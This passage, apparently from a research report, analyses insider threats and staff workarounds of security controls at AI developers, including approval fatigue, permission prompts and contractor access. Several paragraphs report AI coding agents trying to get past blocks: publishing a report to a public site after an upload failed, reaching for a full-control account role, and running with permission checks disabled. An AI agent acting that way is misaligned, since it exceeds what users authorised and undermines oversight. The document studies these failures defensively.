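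The unit had also made the rule he was breaking less clear. Its leaders encouraged technicians to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The inspector general judged this improper, because the briefings contained more secret material than technicians needed and made it harder to question anyone's interest in such material. A technician who read intelligence reports could seem merely enthusiastic. Nobody monitored what staff printed, either.

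Unlike managers who tolerate workarounds because they save time, Teixeira's superiors objected to his behaviour. They kept the matter within the unit partly because they thought the official response would be worse than the problem. Fear of an official response can lead people to conceal the warning signs it depends on.

### The recording device at OpenAI

The central facts of the OpenAI case are allegations still before the court. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recording device on 30 September 2026, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted.

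On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. They say cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. On 5 October he allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag left in another room and found his wallet and a similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

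Some later accounts say the 5 October footage shows him planting the device. That does not fit the Justice Department's dates, since OpenAI staff had found the first recorder five days earlier.

Nothing in the public record suggests that a colleague's workaround helped him. But the case illustrates the detection problem, because some of the alleged acts look much stranger than others. A colleague would not readily accept an innocent explanation for a recorder wrapped in toilet paper. But prosecutors also say that he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which officials would probably attend meetings with Saudi ministers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Employees routinely search internal documents, especially at a company with broad internal access. In a filing reported in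 November, prosecutors added that he had uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). Honest employees also do both for convenience.

According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), prosecutors say they later found dozens of meeting recordings dating up to September, some with AI-generated transcripts. They say many of the discussions may contain trade secrets. If the prosecutors are right, the recording had gone on for some time before anyone found the device.

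The defence's request for release said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, had first ordered him held as a flight risk, but on 24 November allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Tse as saying that the government had "no spy story" at that point. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release because of his Saudi contacts, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). Ifeng reported in November 2026 that Alfozan had pleaded not guilty. No trial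 has taken place.

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers quickly concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on what staff can access. Such controls might have blocked the searches about executives' travel, but they would have done little about a microphone in a meeting room. Every extra restriction on searching would also stop honest staff from finding documents they need.

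### Suspicion, resentment and concealment

A company that responds to these cases by watching everyone more closely risks creating the disloyalty it fears. In the CERT and Secret Service sabotage study, 85% of the attackers had held a grievance before they acted, and revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases. Bunn and Sagan likewise warn against ignoring disgruntled staff. Neither source shows that surveillance caused the grievances, and the usual triggers in the CERT cases were dismissals, disputes with the employer and demotions.

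Thiel and colleagues tested the effect of monitoring more directly in *Stripped of Agency* (2021). In a survey of more than 100 American employees, those whose employers monitored them were more likely to disobey instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. This could be because companies monitor staff who already misbehave, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave about 200 employees tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and told half that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. The researchers suggested that people who feel watched feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly.

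Across many workplaces, electronic monitoring seems to have only a small effect on harmful behaviour. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples and found a correlation of 0.09 between the two, which would explain less than 1% of the variation. Monitoring was also associated with slightly more stress and had no measurable link with performance. But studies of average employees may miss the person who matters here, since one resentful engineer with access to a model's weights is enough to cause harm.

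Monitoring can also work. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Identified theft fell by 22% and revenue rose by 7%, apparently because staff put more effort into honest work. But the software looked for a specific trace that a waiter's theft leaves in the sales records. A rule against copying files covers hundreds of harmless acts as well as the rare theft, so monitoring for violations would require many more honest people to explain what they did.

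Concealment can cancel out the benefit in the detection example. Suppose a crackdown cuts flagged violations from 300 a week to 30, but staff have stopped only 30 of the rest and moved the other 240 to personal phones and private chats. Although the security team would see a 90% drop, staff would still be breaking the rule 270 times a week. A thief who used the same private channels would not appear among the flagged events.

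## What the research predicts for controls on weights and unreleased models

A security team that could predict which controls staff will work around would know where harmless violations are most likely to hide a theft. In *A Workaround Design System for Anticipating, Designing, and/or Preventing Workarounds*, Alter (2015) proposed that designers list the obstacles users will meet in a new system, imagine how users might get round each one, and adjust the design before anyone uses it. He had not tested the method, and he acknowledged that nobody can foresee every workaround. But research on hospitals and offices suggests which features of a rule lead people to avoid it, so an AI developer could do a similar exercise for its own controls.

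### Three questions about a control

Staff are more likely to work around a control when it often interrupts their work, which makes a workaround seem necessary, and when they have an easier route to the same goal. They are less willing to take that route if they and their colleagues accept the reason for the control, although in the surveys colleagues' expectations mattered much less for a specific rule than for security policy in general.

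A control that never interrupts anyone will see few workarounds even if staff think it is pointless. A control that interrupts people all day but leaves no way round it will cause complaints, delays and abandoned work instead. A rough estimate therefore multiplies the factors:

workarounds per week = people × blocked tasks per person per week × share with an easier route × share willing to take it

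For seven controls, the answers are roughly as follows.

| Control | How often it interrupts work | Easier route | Do staff see the reason? | Predicted workarounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Almost never for a speed limit; often for a full block | Hard to find, because the network enforces the limit | Mostly | Very few under a speed limit, some under a full block |
| Two-party authorization | At every request | A colleague who approves without checking | Yes for weights, less so for routine files | Few bypasses, many empty approvals |
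| Software allowlists | Whenever someone wants a new tool | Web tools, personal devices, home-made scripts | Often not | Many |
| Time-limited access | When a job outlasts the permission | Asking for more time than the job needs, or keeping a copy | Partly | Some |
| Compartmentalization | Whenever work depends on another team | Conversation, or an AI assistant with wide access | Partly | Many, mostly unrecorded |
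| Monitoring of model use | Almost never | A tool or account that nobody monitors | Opinions differ | Few deliberate ones |
| Contractor access | When the assigned model or tool falls short | Shared logins, weak platforms | Rarely | Many departures, often not for work |

These entries are judgements, and people who work under the controls might answer differently. Small changes in a control can also change the prediction. A speed limit on outgoing data does not hinder most staff. But during the security effort it began in April 2026, Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Engineers who need to fetch something from outside must now ask someone to open a path, so this version should lead to more workarounds.

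Compartmentalization is hard to enforce because it is often easier to ask a friend for restricted information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research tools with broad access may also show people information from projects they have no clearance for. An employee who asks an assistant how to fix a training problem may not realise that the answer came from a restricted project. That would be a fault in the control, but it would become a workaround if she noticed and kept asking.

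### Why weights should see fewer workarounds

The main prediction is that staff will seldom work around controls on direct access to weights, but will much more often work around controls on unreleased models and research information. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 30 people at a company need the weight files, and each is blocked on a task twice a week. If technical barriers leave an easier route in only 5% of cases, and one person in five would take it, the company can expect 0.6 workarounds a week, or about 31 a year.

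Suppose also that 2,000 people use unreleased models or internal research documents, and each is blocked once a week. Half the time, a colleague or another tool can supply what they need, and again one person in five would take that route. That makes 200 workarounds a week, or 10,400 a year. Both groups are equally willing to break a rule, so the whole difference comes from the number of people and the number of open routes.

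In this example, the 31 workarounds involving weights would do more expected harm in total than the other 10,400 if the expected loss from each were more than about 330 times that from each of the others. A difference that large is plausible when a workaround leaves a copy of a leading model outside guarded storage.

The low estimate depends heavily on the weights staying in a few places, where few people have access to them. Weights have leaked from outside the developers, where more people have held the files. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, blamed a January 2024 leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. Neither leak was clearly a workaround, but both show the risk of giving more people access.

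Checkpoints are the weak point inside a company because researchers use them daily and there may be hundreds for each finished model. If a company guards finished models closely but treats checkpoints as ordinary project files, the prediction for weights will hold only for finished models.

Tighter rules can also lead to more workarounds for a while. Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Some people who lost that access probably still have to do the tasks they needed it for, and their old teammates may still be able to help them. If the research applies to AI developers, new workarounds should appear first in those teams.

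The temptation to work around access controls on unreleased models grows as the models improve. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's internal Model 2 was a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks. An employee without access to such a model can ask a colleague to run a question through it, which takes a minute and looks in the log like the colleague's own work.

### Approval by habit

Outright bypasses of two-party authorization are likely to be rare, because the system will not release the files until somebody approves the request. The control's weakness is that a colleague can approve a request without examining it and still follow the procedure, so the log will not reveal the problem.

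The best direct evidence on second checks comes from a children's hospital in Australia. For *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. For 92.5% of the 3,563, the second nurse checked after the first had shared information that could influence the answer. Only 36 doses, or 1%, got a fully independent check.

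The required second checks had no measurable link with fewer errors, but the comparison was weak because few doses went without one. Errors were less common when the second check was optional and nurses chose to do it. Nurses may have asked for a second check when they had a real doubt, or the more careful nurses may have asked more often. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, so the hospital spent a lot of time on a procedure that nurses mostly performed in form only.

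Requests for model weights have the same weakness. The approver sees a name and a reason, both supplied by the person asking, and usually has no separate way to check the reason. Refusing also means telling a colleague that her word is not enough, so approving is the more polite choice.

Code review, in which a second engineer reads a change to a program before it takes effect, is the closest everyday equivalent at a technology company to approving an access request. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) found that the typical change at Google got through review in under four hours and that developers there were largely content with the process. So engineers will accept review if it is quick and they see the point of it. But *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found that only a small share of reviewers' comments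 at Microsoft concerned defects, although finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing. The approver of an access request has less to go on than a code reviewer, who can read the change itself.

Anthropic uses automated checks to flag training tasks that reward cheating or don't work. It found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training longer than they should have been. Anthropic did not say whether the reviewers acted out of habit, haste or honest disagreement.

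### Permission prompts

The largest body of data on routine approval concerns people supervising software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asks its user for permission before it runs many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because an attentive user would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they examine a whole plan, which they can judge, more closely than a small command late in a long series.

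Anthropic then ran a controlled test with 1,053 professional testers hired by a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

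Fatigue explains only part of this result, since five testers in six missed the danger even when they were fresh. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer would. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing the prompts with the automated check. Even if real engineers caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half of them.

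These rates also suggest how much a second approver might add at an AI developer. If approvers refuse a thief's request 13.6% of the time, a thief who needs one approval succeeds 86% of the time. If permissions expire and he needs five approvals, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.864⁵, or about 52%. For approvers as tired as the testers were after 50 prompts, it is about 23%. Expiry therefore makes the second approver more useful, but it also produces more requests, which may tire approvers. The calculation assumes each decision is independent, but a colleague who has approved a request once will probably approve the next one too.

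### Shortcuts passed on to AI agents

In Anthropic's data, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off the permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands that control the computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. By June 2026, nearly half of the command-line version's active users had written rules that allowed some of these commands without a prompt, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

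Anthropic built these options into the product, so a hobbyist who uses them is not working around a control, but an employee whose company requires the prompts is. The software company Gusto adopted the automated check because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely.

An employee who asks a colleague for a checkpoint decides to do so each time, at least until it becomes a habit. A standing rule applies to every later task, including ones where she would have wanted to be prompted. The helper agents that deleted jobs at Anthropic had inherited a standing instruction.

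Agents can also work around an obstacle that the employee never knew about. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an employee asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account. The automated check stopped both attempts. A careless colleague might have done the same, but these employees had asked only for a report or a billing login.

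Agents therefore raise the first two terms of the estimate without making anyone more willing to break a rule. An engineer who runs four agents at once has four workers running into access blocks for her, and each may have her permissions.

### Skilled staff under deadlines

Most of the evidence on workarounds comes from nurses, doctors and office workers. AI researchers differ from them in ways that could make the predictions too low or too high.

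Skilled employees can often build what the official system lacks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai, whose colleagues hated approval prompts but whose company considered skipping them too dangerous. As a side project, he built a tool that sent sensitive requests to a person for review, and he dropped it when Anthropic released an official equivalent. Kai's project resembled shadow security, but it was much better made than improvised measures such as deleting a file from a memory stick. He still reviews each step himself when his work affects other teams. Skill makes workarounds easier to create and may make some of them safer.

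Skilled staff may also complain openly, since employers compete to hire them. In February 2026, engineers at Amazon objected to rules requiring approval to use Claude Code for production work, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026). The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, later reported that Amazon had lifted its ban on outside coding tools, which it had imposed to improve its own tool. The complaints may have contributed to the change, though the newsletter's summary does not say so.

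Other developers have similar rules. Meta limited its applied AI engineers' use of rival coding tools in June 2026 for fear that a rival's model could accidentally shape the tools it was building, according to The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026). An engineer may find a legal worry like this less persuasive than the threat of a stolen model, especially if she works fastest with the forbidden tool.

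Competitive deadlines push employees towards more workarounds. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives in 2026 to warn that the company was not doing enough about security. The executives replied that tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The warning was about model testing, not staff access, but employees who hear such an answer learn that speed takes priority over security when the two conflict. Security sometimes takes priority, however, as when Anthropic stopped most work on new product features in April 2026 until its teams had met security conditions.

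### The objection that committed staff will comply

Many people at AI developers take the dangers of their work very seriously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Someone who believes this seems unlikely to leave a model's weights in a shared folder. For a researcher who fears the misuse of AI, following the rule that protects the weights is part of the mission, whereas a nurse may skip a scan because the rule competes with helping the patient in front of her.

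But committed employees elsewhere still used workarounds. In the multinational company that Kirlappos and colleagues studied, nearly all the employees said they actively protected information, yet more than a third described getting past a block by unofficial means. Twelve of the 118 kept local copies of working files because the connection to the company network was slow or unreliable. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) observed nurses at work and found that they usually worked around a problem to keep care going and seldom told anyone who could remove its cause. They did this partly out of dedication, because they saw coping alone as good nursing.

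The commitment did affect behaviour when complying was easy. Nineteen of the 118 employees said they behaved securely because the secure option took almost no effort or was part of something they had to do anyway, such as clearing a shared desk at the end of the day. Twenty-one said that news of past security incidents made them more aware of the need for care. Concern about AI risk should similarly help most with controls that are quick to follow and have an obvious purpose.

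Moral objection to bypassing a control may help least where the control delays safety work. A researcher who believes an unreleased model is dangerous, but must wait two days for permission to test it, can argue that the delay is itself a risk. In neutralization theory, this is an appeal to higher loyalties, and she may be right. Some staff also see controls on research secrets as largely commercial, so people who would never take the weights might discuss a training method with a friend at another company. Moral objection is therefore strong for weights, weaker for unreleased models, and weakest for secrets and software rules.

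### The predictions and the recorded cases

None of the recorded cases involves staff working around a control to reach a model's weights, which fits the main prediction. This is weak support, because a successful workaround would probably stay hidden, and some of the exceptions and bypasses that Anthropic acknowledged in May 2025 may have involved weights.

The contractor cases fit the prediction better. Contractors reached models outside their assignments, on a platform that few people at Anthropic were watching. The Discord group also got access through outside firms. It used information leaked in a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The prediction was right about where a control would fail, but friction was probably not the cause. The forum members, and probably the contractors too, wanted the model for their own purposes.

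Gladstone AI described unsupervised experiments on laptops. These fit the prediction that people will use whatever is nearest when the official system is slow, if there was an official system at the time and a rule requiring people to use it.

The most sensitive systems are not necessarily the safest from shortcuts. One old instruction was enough to turn off the helper agents' permission checks on a cluster that held very sensitive resources. Strong technical barriers may protect the weights while the permission checks on software running next to them depend on a line of text. An estimate of how likely workarounds are has to use the strength of the barrier each person or agent actually meets, regardless of the value of the files behind it.

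The three questions also did not help predict the largest failure on record by number of people, the eleven months without classifiers against biological weapons, because it could happen without any employee feeling blocked. The Amazon engineers only partly fit the prediction for software allowlists, which was many quiet workarounds, because the reports describe open protest. Some engineers may have done both, but those who quietly used a forbidden tool had no reason to tell a journalist.

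The predictions for two-party authorization, time-limited access and compartmentalization remain untested. No developer has published how many requests approvers refuse, how long they spend on each, or how often staff ask for more time than they use. The companies probably have most of these figures in their logs. If approvers at an AI developer spent minutes on each request and regularly refused some, the prediction that approval becomes a formality would be wrong.

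The prediction for monitoring is untested partly because many controls on internal use may not exist yet. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Staff don't need to work around a safeguard that isn't in use, so a company may see its first workarounds only after it starts to enforce one.

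## Measures that reduce workarounds

Few researchers have counted workarounds before and after an organisation changed its controls. Most of the evidence on remedies comes from related measures, such as how long a login takes, how often staff open records without a work reason, or how many click on a simulated phishing email. Some remedies improved these measures, and a few worsened them.

### Making the secure route quicker

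Google's logins became safer and faster when it moved its staff to hardware security keys. Staff had been typing a one-time code after their password, and a fake login page can collect that code too and use it on the real site within seconds. With a key, the employee only has to touch the device. The key signs a message that includes the address of the site the browser is visiting, so a signature collected by a fake page is useless elsewhere.

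In *Security Keys* (2016), the Google engineers Lang, Czeskis and colleagues reported that staff took almost two thirds less time to log in with a key than with a code. About 3% of logins with codes failed, compared with none with keys. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in 2018 that none of Google's more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since the company made keys compulsory in early 2017.

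Google measured the effect of security keys on login speed and phishing, not on workarounds. Keys should still make password sharing, a common workaround, harder, because a colleague can no longer log in with a password alone. They don't stop a clinician from leaving a session open for the next person. People also lose keys, and an employee locked out without a spare has a good reason to borrow someone's session, so the company needs a quick way to replace lost keys.

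Routine password changes, meant to limit how long a stolen password works, added friction and gave little protection. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) studied passwords from old university accounts whose owners had to choose a new one every three months. Many owners had made a small, predictable edit, such as raising a number at the end by one. For 17% of the accounts, someone who knew an earlier password could guess the next one in fewer than five tries. An attacker who also had a stolen file of scrambled passwords to test guesses against could work out 41% of the new passwords from the old ones within three seconds each.

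The benefit of regular password changes would be modest even if everyone chose a fresh random password each time. Suppose an attacker can try every possible password once in a year. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it within the year. If it changes every three months, the attacker tries a quarter of the possibilities in each period and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. More frequent changes cannot push this below about 63%.

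In 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose password guidance federal agencies follow, advised against making users change passwords routinely. The 2025 revision of the guidance forbids the practice and requires a new password only when there is evidence that the old one is compromised.

Anthropic's hourly re-authentication has the same purpose as password expiry but avoids its main fault, which is that employees can choose a new password that resembles the last. Software issues each new credential instead. Short-lived access therefore makes sense when software handles the renewal and the employee only touches a security key.

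Waits for a colleague's approval are harder to shorten. In the invented case, the researcher's only approver was on a plane. If each approver is independently out of reach 20% of the time, a request that any of four people can approve gets stuck only about 0.2% of the time (0.2⁴). But a thief could then pick the most careless of the four, or try another after a refusal. The company can limit this by assigning requests to whoever is on duty and showing each approver any earlier refusals.

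### Exceptions that become routine

Some blocked tasks are legitimate and can't wait. Hospitals handle these through emergency access, often called "breaking the glass". A doctor whose permissions don't cover a patient can open the record by giving a reason, and the system logs who opened it for review. This way the doctor doesn't need to borrow someone else's login.

Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined a month of access logs from hospitals in central Norway that relied heavily on such a mechanism. Staff used it for 54% of the roughly 99,000 patients whose records they opened, and 43% of the roughly 12,000 users used it. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this use was too common to count as an exception. Most of the reasons staff gave were uninformative, much like the "important" that doctors typed in the study by Röder and colleagues.

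The hospitals could not have reviewed every use of the mechanism. Even one use for each of those records would have meant about 53,000 events a month. At two minutes each, checking them would have taken nearly 1,800 hours, or eleven people working full time. Someone could have used the mechanism to snoop on a neighbour with little fear of being caught.

Røstad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in the log showed which kinds of access the ordinary permissions wrongly left out. The hospitals could have used them to fix the permissions and make exceptions rare again. An AI developer could do the same with access to model weights. If three people on one team use emergency access for the same task in a month, someone should change the team's permissions or decide that the team should not do the task.

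Emergency access to weights would need tighter limits than the hospitals had. The system could open the files only inside guarded storage, alert the security team at once, and end access after a few hours. Someone outside the employee's team should read the reason given for each use within a day or two, which is feasible for five events a week but not for 5,000. If Anthropic counted the reasons behind the exceptions and bypasses it has acknowledged, it would learn which ones it could remove without creating new workarounds.

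### Making shadow practices official

A company can also use violations to learn about its rules. *"Shadow Security" as a Tool for the Learning Organization* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2015) argues that a company can turn the precautions employees invent into official controls. Suppose the security team learns that researchers pass checkpoints to former teammates. By asking about the practice, the team might find that people want a quick comparison with an old model and share only with people they know. It could then offer official loans within secure storage. Each loan would take a minute to request, be recorded under the borrower's name and expire after a week.

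Some evidence supports this approach. The second company that Kirlappos studied provided quicker access, and in Claude Code an automated check replaced most permission prompts. Both measures seem to have removed a reason for workarounds while maintaining or improving protection.

The evidence against this approach is that partial fixes move the problem elsewhere, as the second company's password manager did. Kirlappos and colleagues also warned that shadow practices are sometimes less secure than employees think, so a company that approves one unchanged may make a weak habit permanent. The interviews contain no count of violations before and after a change, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

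Security teams may also lack the skills to reduce friction. Hielscher and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced security managers for *Lacking the Tools and Support to Fix Friction* (2023). The managers knew that friction was a serious cause of non-compliance but had little idea how to measure or reduce it. An AI developer has an advantage because it employs many people who design software, but it would have to release some of them from other work.

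### Warnings, penalties and training

Surveys found only a weak link between the severity of punishment and compliance. Workplace trials found more varied effects, with quick, specific feedback working better than threats or general instruction.

The trial closest to access control took place at a large American medical centre. Jiang and colleagues (2022) followed 444 employees whom monitoring software had flagged for opening patient records without authorization. The same night, 219 of them received an email telling them that the hospital had noticed. Four of these employees (2%) opened records without authorization again, compared with 90 (40%) of the 225 who received no email. The email contained little threat, but it raised each person's estimate of the chance of being caught, which is *d* in the break-even formula.

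Much of this conduct was probably driven by curiosity about relatives or colleagues rather than a need to finish a blocked task. A doctor who needed the record for her work would have opened it again or used someone else's login. So the result should apply best to people like the contractors who explored Mythos Preview. For the researcher with a deadline, an email saying that her workaround had been noticed would help only if it also told her how to get the checkpoint properly.

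Monitoring can lose its effect, and stopping it can even do harm. Staats and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 20 million occasions on which staff in 71 hospital units should have cleaned their hands, with electronic badges recording whether they did. Compliance rose sharply when the monitoring began and started to slip after about two years. In units that ended the monitoring, compliance fell below its original level. The researchers thought the monitoring might have replaced the habits and motives that had supported hand-washing.

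A small penalty can also make people more likely to break a rule. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) describes an experiment in which six of ten Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled in those centres and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service. A developer that gives an engineer a mild, predictable reprimand for sharing a file might likewise see more sharing, because the reprimand would fall short of the break-even penalty and could also weaken her reluctance to share.

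The largest trials of security training concern phishing. Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course were no less likely to fall for the emails. Those who received training after clicking fell for them only 1.7 percentage points less often than an untrained group, partly because most people left the training page within a minute. Lain and colleagues (2022) similarly tested more than 14,000 employees of another organisation over 15 months, and found that training people after they clicked could make them more likely to click.

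These phishing trials can't show whether training reduces workarounds, because falling for a phishing email is a mistake and using a workaround is a choice. They suggest, though, that short lessons rarely change behaviour. Training has a better chance of working with people who don't know the rule, like many of those in the Dutch study of shadow IT. It doesn't help someone who knows the rule and is waiting for an approval.

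### Channels for reporting problems

A company can redesign a rule only if it learns that people are breaking it. In December 2025 Anthropic published its policy for reporting noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report anonymously through an outside service, NAVEX, to the officer responsible for the scaling policy. Under the July 2026 version of the scaling policy, Anthropic must also let staff report to at least one executive who is not that officer's subordinate. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, document its findings, protect the person who reported and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

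The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, welcomed the publication of Anthropic's whistleblowing policy but called the policy partial. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (AIWI, 2025) noted that it omits other misconduct and breaches of law, which Anthropic handles under policies it had not published. AIWI found it unclear how the policies fit together, what legal basis the promised protection has, and how far the policy covers research partners and the extended workforce. It also asked for public figures on how many people use the channel and what happens to them. In its scaling policy, Anthropic promises regular updates to the board but no regular public figures.

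AIWI also cites a reason for caution about internal channels. In 2021, 75% of successful whistleblowers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first reported inside their company, and 95% of the retaliation cases the commission documented involved people who had done so. The two figures describe different groups, so they don't show how much internal reporting raises the risk of retaliation. People who face retaliation at work have an extra reason to go to a regulator, which would inflate the 95%.

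OpenAI's channel covers more subjects. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged the company's 13-page policy the most comprehensive published by a leading AI company. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised an earlier version for sending reports through the legal team, whose duty is to defend the company. The new version gives a compliance team a larger role. According to AIWI, it still offers no appeal and does not explain how the company checks that the channel works.

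Most evidence on what makes people report comes from whistleblowing to governments. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries and concludes that programmes work better when they pay whistleblowers, protect them and let them stay anonymous. Because all 30 people in the cases spoke up, the study cannot show how much each feature would have influenced people who stayed silent.

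None of these channels is designed for reporting workarounds. A colleague could use Anthropic's channel to report that a team approves requests for weights without reading them, since the company has promised to maintain that control. A researcher could hardly use it to report that approvals take two days, because a slow rule isn't a violation. Protection from retaliation also wouldn't cover the teammate who copied the checkpoint if he reported his own violation.

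Aviation has a partial answer to the last problem. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own errors to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. If a pilot reports within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. The waiver excludes deliberate violations, though, and a workaround is deliberate by definition. An AI developer would have to go further and promise, for instance, that anyone who discloses a workaround before an investigation begins will keep their job, provided they took nothing out of the company. Thieves who expected to be caught might abuse this promise by passing off a stolen copy as a workaround, so the company would still need to check where the file had gone.

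### Contractors and outside evaluators

Most of these measures are harder to apply to contractors and evaluators, who work for other organisations. A developer cannot redesign a vendor's working day, and a vendor's staff may never see the developer's reporting policy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out controls for outside organisations that test models for danger. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published the paper with support from Google. The paper drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in total.

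Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, they can see some of its inner workings or adjust its training, and at the highest they can see everything, including the weights. The researchers rated how much each level would contribute to seven kinds of harm, including theft, tampering and accidental exposure. Even question-and-answer access was rated high for defeating a model's safeguards and medium for misuse of stolen credentials.

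Two of the risks, compromised credentials and access that outlasts the job, make many of the others worse. For compromised credentials, the paper recommends hardware keys, least privilege, monitoring for unusual use, and a check of the evaluator's security before it gets access. For access that outlasts the job, it recommends credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for when a contract ends, and a search for dormant accounts. It makes developers responsible for the technical measures, while developers and evaluators share most of the contractual and procedural ones.

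Least privilege would have limited the contractor incident of April 2026. But the proposals do not cover data-labelling contractors, and vetting would be far more expensive for them. The Next Web reported that many of Anthropic's vendors could not have screened out even the less expert group of would-be weapon makers that the company plans for. Screening 50,000 people properly, at one hour each, would take 50,000 hours. It would be cheaper to keep the safeguards on for everyone who only rates answers and to vet in depth the smaller number of red-teamers who need them off. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

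Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative, and nobody appears to have tested the controls together. They rate lingering access as not applicable to evaluators who can read a model's internals, which looks wrong because an evaluator who kept that access could go on copying new versions of the weights.

The paper also gives less attention to the friction evaluators face than to the threat they pose. An evaluator whose access window closes before the tests are finished has a motive to save extra transcripts or keep a colleague's session open. A fast way to extend the window would remove most of that motive.

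### Where a slow control is worth it

Any measure that makes access easier for honest staff may also make it easier for a thief. Whether a slow control is worth the delay depends mainly on how many people it slows down and whether the company could undo the harm from a theft.

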